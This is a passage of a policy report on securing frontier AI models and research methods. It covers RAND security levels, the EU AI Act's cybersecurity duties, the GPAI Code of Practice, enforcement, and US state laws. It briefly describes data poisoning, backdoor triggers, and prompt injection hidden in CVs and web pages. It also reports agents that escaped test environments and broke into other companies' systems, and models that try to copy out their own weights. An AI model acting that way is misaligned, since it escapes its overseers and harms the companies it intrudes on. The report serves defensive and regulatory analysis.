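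Methods are much harder to guard than weights. A useful idea may fit into 2,000 characters of text, which would take two milliseconds to leave a data centre with an outbound limit of 1 megabyte per second. Someone can also memorize it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which methods could leak, most of them from the earlier study. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into careless conversation, and recruiting former staff. AI coding assistants are a growing concern, because an assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another.

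The new scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the protection that RAND recommends for weights.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important computers for break-ins, private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, encrypted communication, exit procedures for departing staff |
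| ISL3 | Formally separate research compartments, no personal devices or removable drives for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules, reporting of personal relationships |
| ISL5 | No one works in more than one top compartment, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

The main idea is compartmentalisation, meaning each person sees only part of the whole. A spy who joins one team can then steal that team's work but not the complete recipe for a model. But AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams, and ISL5 would largely prevent this for the most secret projects. Few researchers would willingly accept its travel rules, either.

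The experts who advised RAND agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 and on the importance of insiders, but disagreed about whether the higher levels justify their costs. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered soundproof rooms and radio shielding essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money.

RAND's evidence is stronger on threats than on how much ISL4 would slow research. RAND's summary of the twenty experts at its May 2025 workshop lists only one in AI research, so the workshop included almost none of the people best placed to estimate the slowdown. The experts rated each route only as feasible or not, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. The results are useful for ranking routes, but small differences in score mean little.

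A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. This lower protection makes sense for a method that competitors will probably discover within months, but less sense for one that would give a rival a lead for years or make freely available models more dangerous.

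For most companies, ISL2 and much of ISL3 offer the best value. ISL2 requires little beyond good habits, and defence contractors already follow rules similar to ISL3. ISL4 is probably worthwhile only for a few projects, and a developer can apply it to those without imposing the same rules on everyone.

### What developers promise

Developers have published policies that link a model's abilities to the protection it should get. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Such policies typically commit the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities and to meeting stricter requirements, including on security, when a model crosses a threshold.

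The policies were voluntary, and RAND found in 2024 that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Several defined a security level only by the attackers it should stop. A promise to resist "criminal groups" is hard to check when the company doesn't say what it will install, change or test. RAND proposed its security levels partly to fill this gap.

Developers can use the levels to make their commitments more precise, but the levels do not specify how much protection a model needs. RAND deliberately left that choice to developers and governments. One company might therefore require SL3 for a model that can help design a biological weapon, while another requires SL4 for a model with the same ability.

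A useful commitment therefore has to specify which model capability triggers the protection, and it has to take effect during training, not at release. It also has to identify which attackers it covers and which it excludes. A policy that excludes insiders falls short of SL3, however many measures it lists, because OC3 includes insiders. A policy that excludes states that target the company directly falls short of SL4.

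The policy should also specify what the company will do if it misses its security target. The company could stop training, withhold the model from release or continue with extra monitoring, and each choice leaves different risks. For example, withholding a model from release does not protect weights that already exist.

### Who checks

RAND's SL2 requires external security reviews. At SL3, a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tries to break in and tests what an insider could do. SL4 adds repeated attempts to steal the weights. These tests are much more informative than a list of installed measures, but the developer usually chooses and pays the testers, and RAND's framework does not require the developer to publish the results.

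The SL5 draft gives developers even more discretion. Each developer decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 and sets the limit on outbound data. Its own security chief or site manager certifies the buildings. The Task Force lists as an open question whether this self-certification offers meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

There is reason to have someone outside the company judge whether a building meets the draft standard. A security chief who refuses to certify a building could delay a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the people who want the run to go ahead may decide the chief's pay. The draft also acknowledges help from security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to follow the standard. Their help makes the requirements more practical, but it is another reason for outside assessment.

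There are good arguments for some self-assessment. Developers know their systems best, and a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. Few outsiders have enough experience with states' hacking methods to test an SL4 system properly. But a developer can let vetted inspectors see the details and publish only their conclusion, the date and what they were allowed to test. Some laws now require developers to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least compare what they promise.

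### What outsiders know about actual levels

There is little public evidence of which security level any particular developer meets. RAND's experts generally believed in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially those at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow many of the practices in ISL1 and ISL2. The SL5 Task Force says current best practice does not reach SL5. These sources give informed impressions of the whole industry, and none reports inspecting a named company.

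Individual facts can support or weaken a developer's claim but rarely settle it. For example, Anthropic limits outbound data, and hardware limits of this kind belong to SL4. But the levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 would also need the rest of that level's measures and everything in the first three levels.

Outsiders can learn more from a single failure. If The Indian Express accurately reported how widely OpenAI's staff could see project details, OpenAI did not meet ISL2 for those projects at the time, because ISL2 allows access to sensitive research only for the teams that need it. However, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and did not describe how OpenAI guarded its weights.

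A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that a developer is secure. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so even the developer may not notice. Outsiders would learn much more from a recent report by an independent team that had tried to steal the weights, especially one that covered how long the team had, what access it started with and how far it got.

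## The European duty for high-risk AI systems

Frontier developers wrote their own security policies and can weaken them. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have less freedom, because Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The EU postponed this requirement in July 2026, and it will first apply on 2 December 2027.

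*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an AI system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already regulates. Alternatively, its developer may intend it for one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and employment. The hiring tool in the earlier example, which ranks applicants for 200 employers, is therefore high-risk, but the garden shop's assistant is not. Developers of frontier models have separate duties under Article 55.

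### Who has to comply

The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. The hiring tool's provider is the software company. The cloud company that runs the tool's servers has no duty under Article 15, so the software company is responsible for the system even though it runs on machines the software company doesn't own.

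The 200 employers are deployers and have lighter duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers have no duty to protect the model from theft. A deployer can take on the developer's duties under Article 25, for example by putting its own name on the system.

The developer must tell deployers what level of cybersecurity to expect and which circumstances could reduce it. A developer that built its system on another company's model needs information from that company to do this, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it will always get enough.

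### What the system has to withstand

The European Commission's *Article 15* treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 concerns errors and faults, such as the wrong server setting that put Thai characters into some of Claude's English answers. If an intruder had made the same change to a high-risk system, paragraph 5 would apply. It requires such systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting "system vulnerabilities".

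This wording leaves some doubt about whether insiders are covered. An employee who changes the scoring instructions to help a friend is probably not a third party. But paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without limiting the duty to attacks by outsiders, so a company that ignored threats from its own staff would be taking a legal risk.

Theft is another awkward case, because copying the weights doesn't alter anything. Paragraph 5 partly covers it by listing confidentiality attacks among AI-specific dangers. The table applies that list to the hiring tool.

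| Listed danger | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the training data | Submits hundreds of false CVs that the company later trains on |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component used in training | Plants a hidden trigger in the open model that the company fine-tunes |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Crafts an input that makes the model err | Hides text in a CV telling the model to rank it first |
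| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts secrets about the model or its data | Works out from the tool's answers whether a certain person's CV was in the training data |
| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model's design or settings | Discovers that repeating a job title 50 times raises the score |

Developers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks. The list is a minimum, according to *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), which breaks down the Act's requirements.

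The list doesn't include stolen cloud keys, container escapes or flipped bits in a GPU, but these can still fall under the general duty in paragraph 5. For example, CodeWall found an SQL injection flaw in McKinsey's Lilli that an outsider could have used to change the assistant's answers. SQL injection isn't an AI-specific attack, but the flaw would have mattered under Article 15 if Lilli had been a high-risk system.

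Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures". Read literally, paragraph 5 does not require a second person to approve changes to the scoring instructions. That would be strange, since such a rule is among the company's cheapest defences.

### What counts as appropriate

The Act sets no numerical level of cybersecurity, so the developer has to work out what is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other measures of performance, but it doesn't mention benchmarks for security.

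The circumstances include who can reach the system. The hiring tool accepts files from any applicant, so opening them in isolated virtual machines is a reasonable precaution. If only a few HR employees could upload files, a container might be enough. The risks depend on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Corrupted rankings matter more in a tool that handles two million CVs than in one that sorts 20 applications a year.

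Article 9 sets out the process for making these judgments. The developer must run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system, document it, and review it regularly, though the Act doesn't fix an interval for the reviews. The developer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Schnitzer and colleagues divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. All 18 in Article 9 concern the process of managing risks, and none is about a particular risk. The researchers call the article a "meta-requirement" because it makes developers look for every known and foreseeable risk, including those that the Act doesn't list. They classed only 27 of the 87 requirements as directly about AI-specific risks. Four AI engineers and researchers from one institution did the classifying, and they agreed least about this category, so the exact count is less reliable than the general pattern.

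A developer cannot reuse an ordinary company risk assessment unchanged for Article 9. The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while most companies also assess their own losses, often first. If a competitor stole the hiring tool's weights, the software company might lose a lot of money without any applicant being worse off. Article 9 would clearly apply if someone secretly lowered the scores of older applicants, even though the company might lose nothing for months.

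Article 9 is also limited to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development, or by giving technical information to others. The software company can design its tool to start only on attested machines, or tell customers which GPU settings to use, but it can do little through design about a weak fence around somebody else's data centre.

### How far the duty reaches into the infrastructure

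Article 15 does not mention infrastructure. Under Recital 76, developers should take infrastructure into account, but only "as appropriate". Courts can use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but an authority cannot fine a company for ignoring a recital. The authority would have to show a breach of Article 15, and could use Recital 76 to argue that "system vulnerabilities" include weaknesses in the infrastructure.

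The binding articles add little about hardware. Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 40 AI-specific sources of risk from them, and only one, from the rules on instructions for use, concerns hardware.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, reads the cybersecurity requirement broadly. Its 2023 report of guiding principles, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, concludes that the requirement applies to the whole AI system, of which a model is only one component. The developer should first assess the security risks of the whole system, then combine ordinary controls, such as access restrictions and updates, with controls against AI-specific attacks.

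This approach suits how attacks happen, because a developer can often compensate for a weakness in the model elsewhere in the system. For example, the hiring company could show recruiters the plain text of each CV.

The JRC's principles are not binding, and its analysis covered the Commission's proposal rather than the final Act. Still, the final text supports the broad reading, because paragraph 5 refers to vulnerabilities of the system, not only of the model.

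The words "as appropriate" probably matter most when the developer rents its machines. Suppose the hiring tool runs on an RTX A6000 shared with other customers, and the host has left error-correcting memory off. The software company cannot rewrite the card's firmware or inspect the host's other customers, but it can ask about the memory and the IOMMU, put the answers into the contract, or pay for a whole GPU. An authority could reasonably expect it to do one of these things. On this reading, "as appropriate" limits what a developer must do about layers it doesn't control, but doesn't excuse it from asking about them. No court has tested this reading, because Article 15 does not apply yet.

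### The draft standard

Most companies would rather follow a checklist than argue about what is appropriate, and the Act lets them do this through harmonised standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The standards are voluntary, and a company can prove compliance in other ways.

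The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard for paragraph 5, called prEN 18282. According to the project record, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, they opened the draft to formal comments on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. That date looks optimistic, because in early November the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still listed only the May draft. After publication, the EU would also have to cite the standard before it created any presumption of conformity.

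The draft takes a developer through much the same steps as any security assessment:

1. Describe the system's purpose, surroundings and assets.
2. Identify its AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
3. Decide which risks matter and which are acceptable.
4. Choose measures against the five dangers listed in paragraph 5. For each danger, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it.
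5. Test the system, including with simulated attacks, and repeat the tests at set points in its life.
6. Document all of this and write the security part of the instructions for use.

If a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a type of system, the developer can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This is sensible in a young field, where a method that works for image recognition may have no equivalent for language models. But two companies can therefore follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

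#### What the draft leaves out

According to the draft's introduction, an AI system's security depends on the infrastructure beneath it. But the draft leaves "conventional cybersecurity requirements for ICT infrastructure" to other standards and rules. Most of the faults described earlier in this report, such as open ports, leaked keys and weak containers, are conventional in this sense.

The boundary isn't always clear. The draft's definitions include attacks in which opening a model file runs hidden code, an old problem with pickle files, and model theft "through direct access". Yet the best defences against a thief with direct access, such as restricted accounts and a cap on outbound data, are conventional ones. A developer could therefore find that the standard covers the threat but not most of the defences against it.

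This gap affects how a company proves compliance more than what it has to do. Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard covers a requirement. If the hiring company followed every clause of prEN 18282 but left its inference server open to the internet, it could still breach Article 15, and the presumption would not apply on that point. It would need other evidence for its infrastructure, such as an audit against ISO/IEC 27001 or a broader catalogue like ETSI EN 304 223. An annex to the draft recommends including AI in a company's ordinary information security management, but the annex is only informative.

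Small developers are the most likely to miss this. A large company already has a security department that looks after servers, while a firm of ten people may buy the one standard with "AI" and "cybersecurity" in its title and assume it is complete.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and other security laws

Some developers will be able to show compliance through a different law. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets minimum security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. These cover the product's design and how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities afterwards (Ludvigsen, 2025, *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*).

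A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The European Commission's *Recital 77* explains this arrangement, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act makes it binding. The developer's risk assessment must cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The developer must still show accuracy and robustness separately.

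This route could work well for a program that schools install to watch for cheating in exams. The developer would assess the whole product once, including the conventional faults that prEN 18282 leaves out. But developers of many other systems can't use it, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own rules, or most services that customers use only through a website. The hiring tool is such a service, so its developer would probably have to rely on Article 15 directly. As adopted, the Cyber Resilience Act also doesn't apply in full until 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first deadline for high-risk systems.

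Two further laws cover organisations instead of products. NIS2, a 2022 directive, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to manage their cybersecurity risks, so it can apply to a cloud company that has no duties under Article 15. DORA, a regulation for the financial sector, requires banks and insurers to manage the risks from their suppliers and computer systems, including any AI they use to assess loans.

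These laws fill part of the gap in the draft standard, but whether they apply depends on a company's sector, its size and the type of product. A small company that sells a high-risk system over the web may fall outside all of them. It would still have to comply with Article 15 and, for personal data such as CVs, the security rules in EU data protection law.

### Compensation for security defects

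Fines go to the state and don't compensate people harmed by insecure products, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive helps some of them. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

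Poor security can make a product defective, because courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Suppose a hacker exploits an old flaw in an AI system that sets insulin doses, and a patient falls ill. The hacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If the manufacturer could have fixed the flaw with an update and didn't, it also cannot escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when it left the factory. Courts presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of Article 15 could help the patient's case.

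The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. An applicant who missed a job because an intruder had altered the hiring tool's rankings would therefore get no compensation under it. For systems like that, the threat of compensation gives developers little reason to prevent harm to others, so the minimum standard in Article 15 matters more.

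### Dates and fines

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The table gives the dates for new systems. The same dates appear in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
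|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The extra time gives CEN and CENELEC a chance to finish their standards, but it also gives attackers time to take advantage of AI that is better at hacking. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow more than tenfold over the 16 months of the first postponement.

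Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the requirements unless their developers significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 15. The exemption is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Parts of the EU's own large databases, such as those for border control, have until 31 December 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

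The exemption gives developers a reason not to redesign old systems thoroughly, because they may lose it if they do. Yet old systems usually need more security work than new ones. Ordinary security updates should not count as significant design changes, and it would help if the Commission confirmed this.

A developer that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, lists the same figures. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000.

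National authorities will enforce these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the money and technical expertise to oversee AI agents properly, and the same shortages could limit inspections of GPU settings or cluster permissions. If an authority investigates only after a reported breach, the law will do little about intrusions that nobody notices.

### The dispute over the wording

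Ludvigsen argues that "appropriate" is a weaker demand than "state of the art", and is surprised that the AI Act does not match the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 on this point. A company could decide that an old, cheap defence is appropriate, whereas a duty to follow the state of the art would make it compare itself with the best available practice.

The difference is smaller than it looks. NIS2 requires organisations to reach a level of security "appropriate to the risks posed", taking into account both the state of the art and the cost. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires an appropriate level of security based on the risks. Article 8 of the AI Act requires developers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. An authority can therefore already ask why a company ignored a defence that its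 competitors use.

Flexible wording is also practical because specific rules can quickly become outdated. In July 2025 NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory against GPUHammer, and 14 months later GPUThor defeated it. A law that named this defence would have needed an amendment before most companies had complied. A single fixed level would also be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, since Annex III includes both exam software and tools for migration control. prEN 18282 likewise describes its aim as proportionate mitigation based on evidence.

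But proportionality depends on honest and competent risk assessments. The developer estimates the risk, chooses the measures and, for most systems in Annex III, carries out its own conformity assessment. A company that underestimates the risk will conclude that few measures are appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. Replacing the word "appropriate" would help less than a harmonised standard that set clear minimum measures for ordinary infrastructure.

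Critics have a stronger case on AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list in paragraph 5 suits attacks at a single point, such as a poisoned dataset or a misleading image. An attacker who controls an agent can instead have it take many small steps that each look harmless. These critics cite a case in which hidden text on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal passwords and code.

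The general duty in paragraph 5 would probably cover that case in a high-risk system, because an outsider altered how the agent behaved. The draft standard also defines this type of attack, under the name indirect prompt injection. But it devotes about a page at most to threats to generative models, and roughly ten to the five listed dangers. Much also depends on the agent's tools and permissions, which the deployer often chooses, although the Act gives deployers few security duties. Many agents are not high-risk systems, so the duty in paragraph 5 does not apply to them.

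Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk AI system to resist unauthorised third parties, but it does not protect outsiders from the system itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having hijacked them, so the duty would not have covered the break-in even if the agents had been part of a high-risk system.

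## Legal duties for developers of the most capable models

The AI Act regulates the models behind such agents separately from high-risk systems. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could spread widely and harm public health, safety or society. Their developers must test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 55 gives regulators a much firmer basis for asking about data centres than Article 15, which does not mention infrastructure.

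The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

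A fixed threshold reflects the computing used to train a model better than it reflects what the model can do. If better methods still halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did for language models up to 2023, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 3.5 × 10^24 in a year. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it must first identify them.

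The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists the threats developers should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets through security policies, technical measures and controls on digital and physical access. Like Recital 76, it is not binding.

### Naming the attackers

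Neither the article nor the recital defines "adequate", so independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show developers how to comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) contains ten commitments. The sixth covers protecting the model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

The developer first writes a security goal that names the attackers its protection must withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given the model's current and likely future capabilities.

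The Code defines the non-state outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. This is almost the same attacker as RAND's OC3, so the Code in effect sets a minimum close to the aim of SL3, without adopting SL3's measures. The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out.

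States are covered only under "other expected threat actors". The developer of a model that can break into well-defended networks would struggle to argue that no state wants the model. But the developer writes the security goal, and a regulator that disagrees with leaving states out has to make the case for adding them.

### The listed measures

The developer then chooses measures that meet its goal, including those in an appendix to the Code. The table gives the main ones.

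| Area | Purpose | Some of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| The company's network | Keep out intruders and malware | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for removable drives, regular updates |
| Stored and running weights | Account for every copy and stop unauthorised copying | A register of copies, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
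| Programs and people that use the weights | Prevent unnecessary access | Individual approvals rechecked at least every six months, code reviews, limits on output rates |
| Insiders, including AI models | Prevent theft and sabotage from within | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks for tampered training data |
| Assurance | Find out whether the other measures work | Outside reviews, simulated break-ins, rewards for finding flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

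Each measure has a stated objective, and a developer can substitute an alternative that achieves it. For example, the Code specifies keeping encryption keys on a type of security chip called a TPM, but a developer could use a separate hardware vault if it justified the substitution to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers. Developers can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable during training.

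Some of the most demanding measures are qualified. Developers need confidential computing only "as appropriate". The objective behind outside security reviews applies only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer with a large security department could decide it needs no outside review. Internal expertise is a poor test, because a skilled team can still have blind spots or managers who don't want to hear about problems.

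The appendix also omits several protections that matter for large data centres: firmware checks, isolation of the management network, precautions against poisoned software packages and a cap on all data leaving the site. Its measures for protecting weights don't cover research methods either, although Recital 115 mentions algorithms. But the appendix is only a minimum. A developer whose goal includes defending against a team of ten professional hackers still has to consider the management network, because the team could use it to reach every server.

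### Models whose weights are public

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must protect them until publication, when the security commitment ends for that model. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. If open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, as Haigh of the NCSC estimates, many closed models will qualify for the exemption within about half a year. Their developers will usually still protect them for commercial reasons.

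The exemption is harder to apply when a closed model is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at hacking. Samwald and colleagues do not specify how to compare such models. Given the Code's purpose, the developer should compare each dangerous capability separately and keep protecting the closed model if it is better than the open model at any of them. Another problem is that if thieves posted a leading model online, its weights would arguably become "publicly available for download", and every developer of a weaker model could then claim the exemption.

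### What developers must report

Before selling a model in the EU, a developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report containing its security goal, its measures, an explanation of how the measures meet the goal, and any available reports from outside security reviews. The Code suggests comparing the measures with guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or it is about to release a better one.

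The developer publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

A developer must report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. The deadline is two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

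### Who has signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list includes no Chinese developers of leading open models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

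Article 55 binds these companies if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, whether or not they sign the Code. Signing mainly changes how they prove compliance. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, which makes its decisions easier to predict. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign need to show compliance in other ways. Meta could therefore use its own security standard, but would have to persuade the AI Office that the standard is adequate.

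Even for a signatory, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, as the Code itself states. A signatory that relies on the Code's exemption for weaker models might therefore not comply with Article 55, which contains no such exemption.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered independent testing, monitoring after release, and security against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

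Such a request comes with a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and can, in extreme cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine for a developer with inadequate security measures is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

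By early November, every company had answered the August questions on security, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

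Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said both companies had filed incident reports. But she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code's five-day deadline is of little use in such cases, because the five days start only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

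By early December, there was still no decision on whether either company had broken the law. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was already investigating them. But on 4 December, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) carried a Reuters report, based on Bloomberg's reporting, that they were expected to face investigations. The October report probably referred to the requests for information, which usually come before formal proceedings.

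Constantin also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. One difficult question is whether it covers a model that escapes during testing in the United States, before its developer has offered it to anyone in Europe. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

### California, New York and Illinois

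American states rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The developer chooses the security practices and can leave out details whose publication would weaken them.

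The law requires the developer to follow its published framework. The developer can still weaken its security promises, but if it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has marked which elements of such a framework come from SB 53 and which from the European Code, which helps developers write one document for both.

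SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model in March and first hurt someone with it in June, the developer would not have to report the theft to California in the months between. Under the European Code, it would have to report the theft within five days of discovering it. Earlier reporting could give other companies time to prepare for attacks.

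New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The table compares these rules with the European ones and with the White House accord of September 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | Does it set a level of security? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, an "adequate" level; the Code names the minimum attackers | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
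| California, SB 53 | Mainly developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | No; developers publish their practices and must follow them | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No; developers publish their practices | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
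| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No | An outside auditor or evaluator that each company works with | None |

For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million. If its training cluster costs $200,000 an hour, as in the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, the European penalty would pay for about ten months of idle time and the Californian one for five hours. California's penalty therefore gives a manager little financial reason to stop a training run for a security check, although several violations, or the publicity, could cost more.

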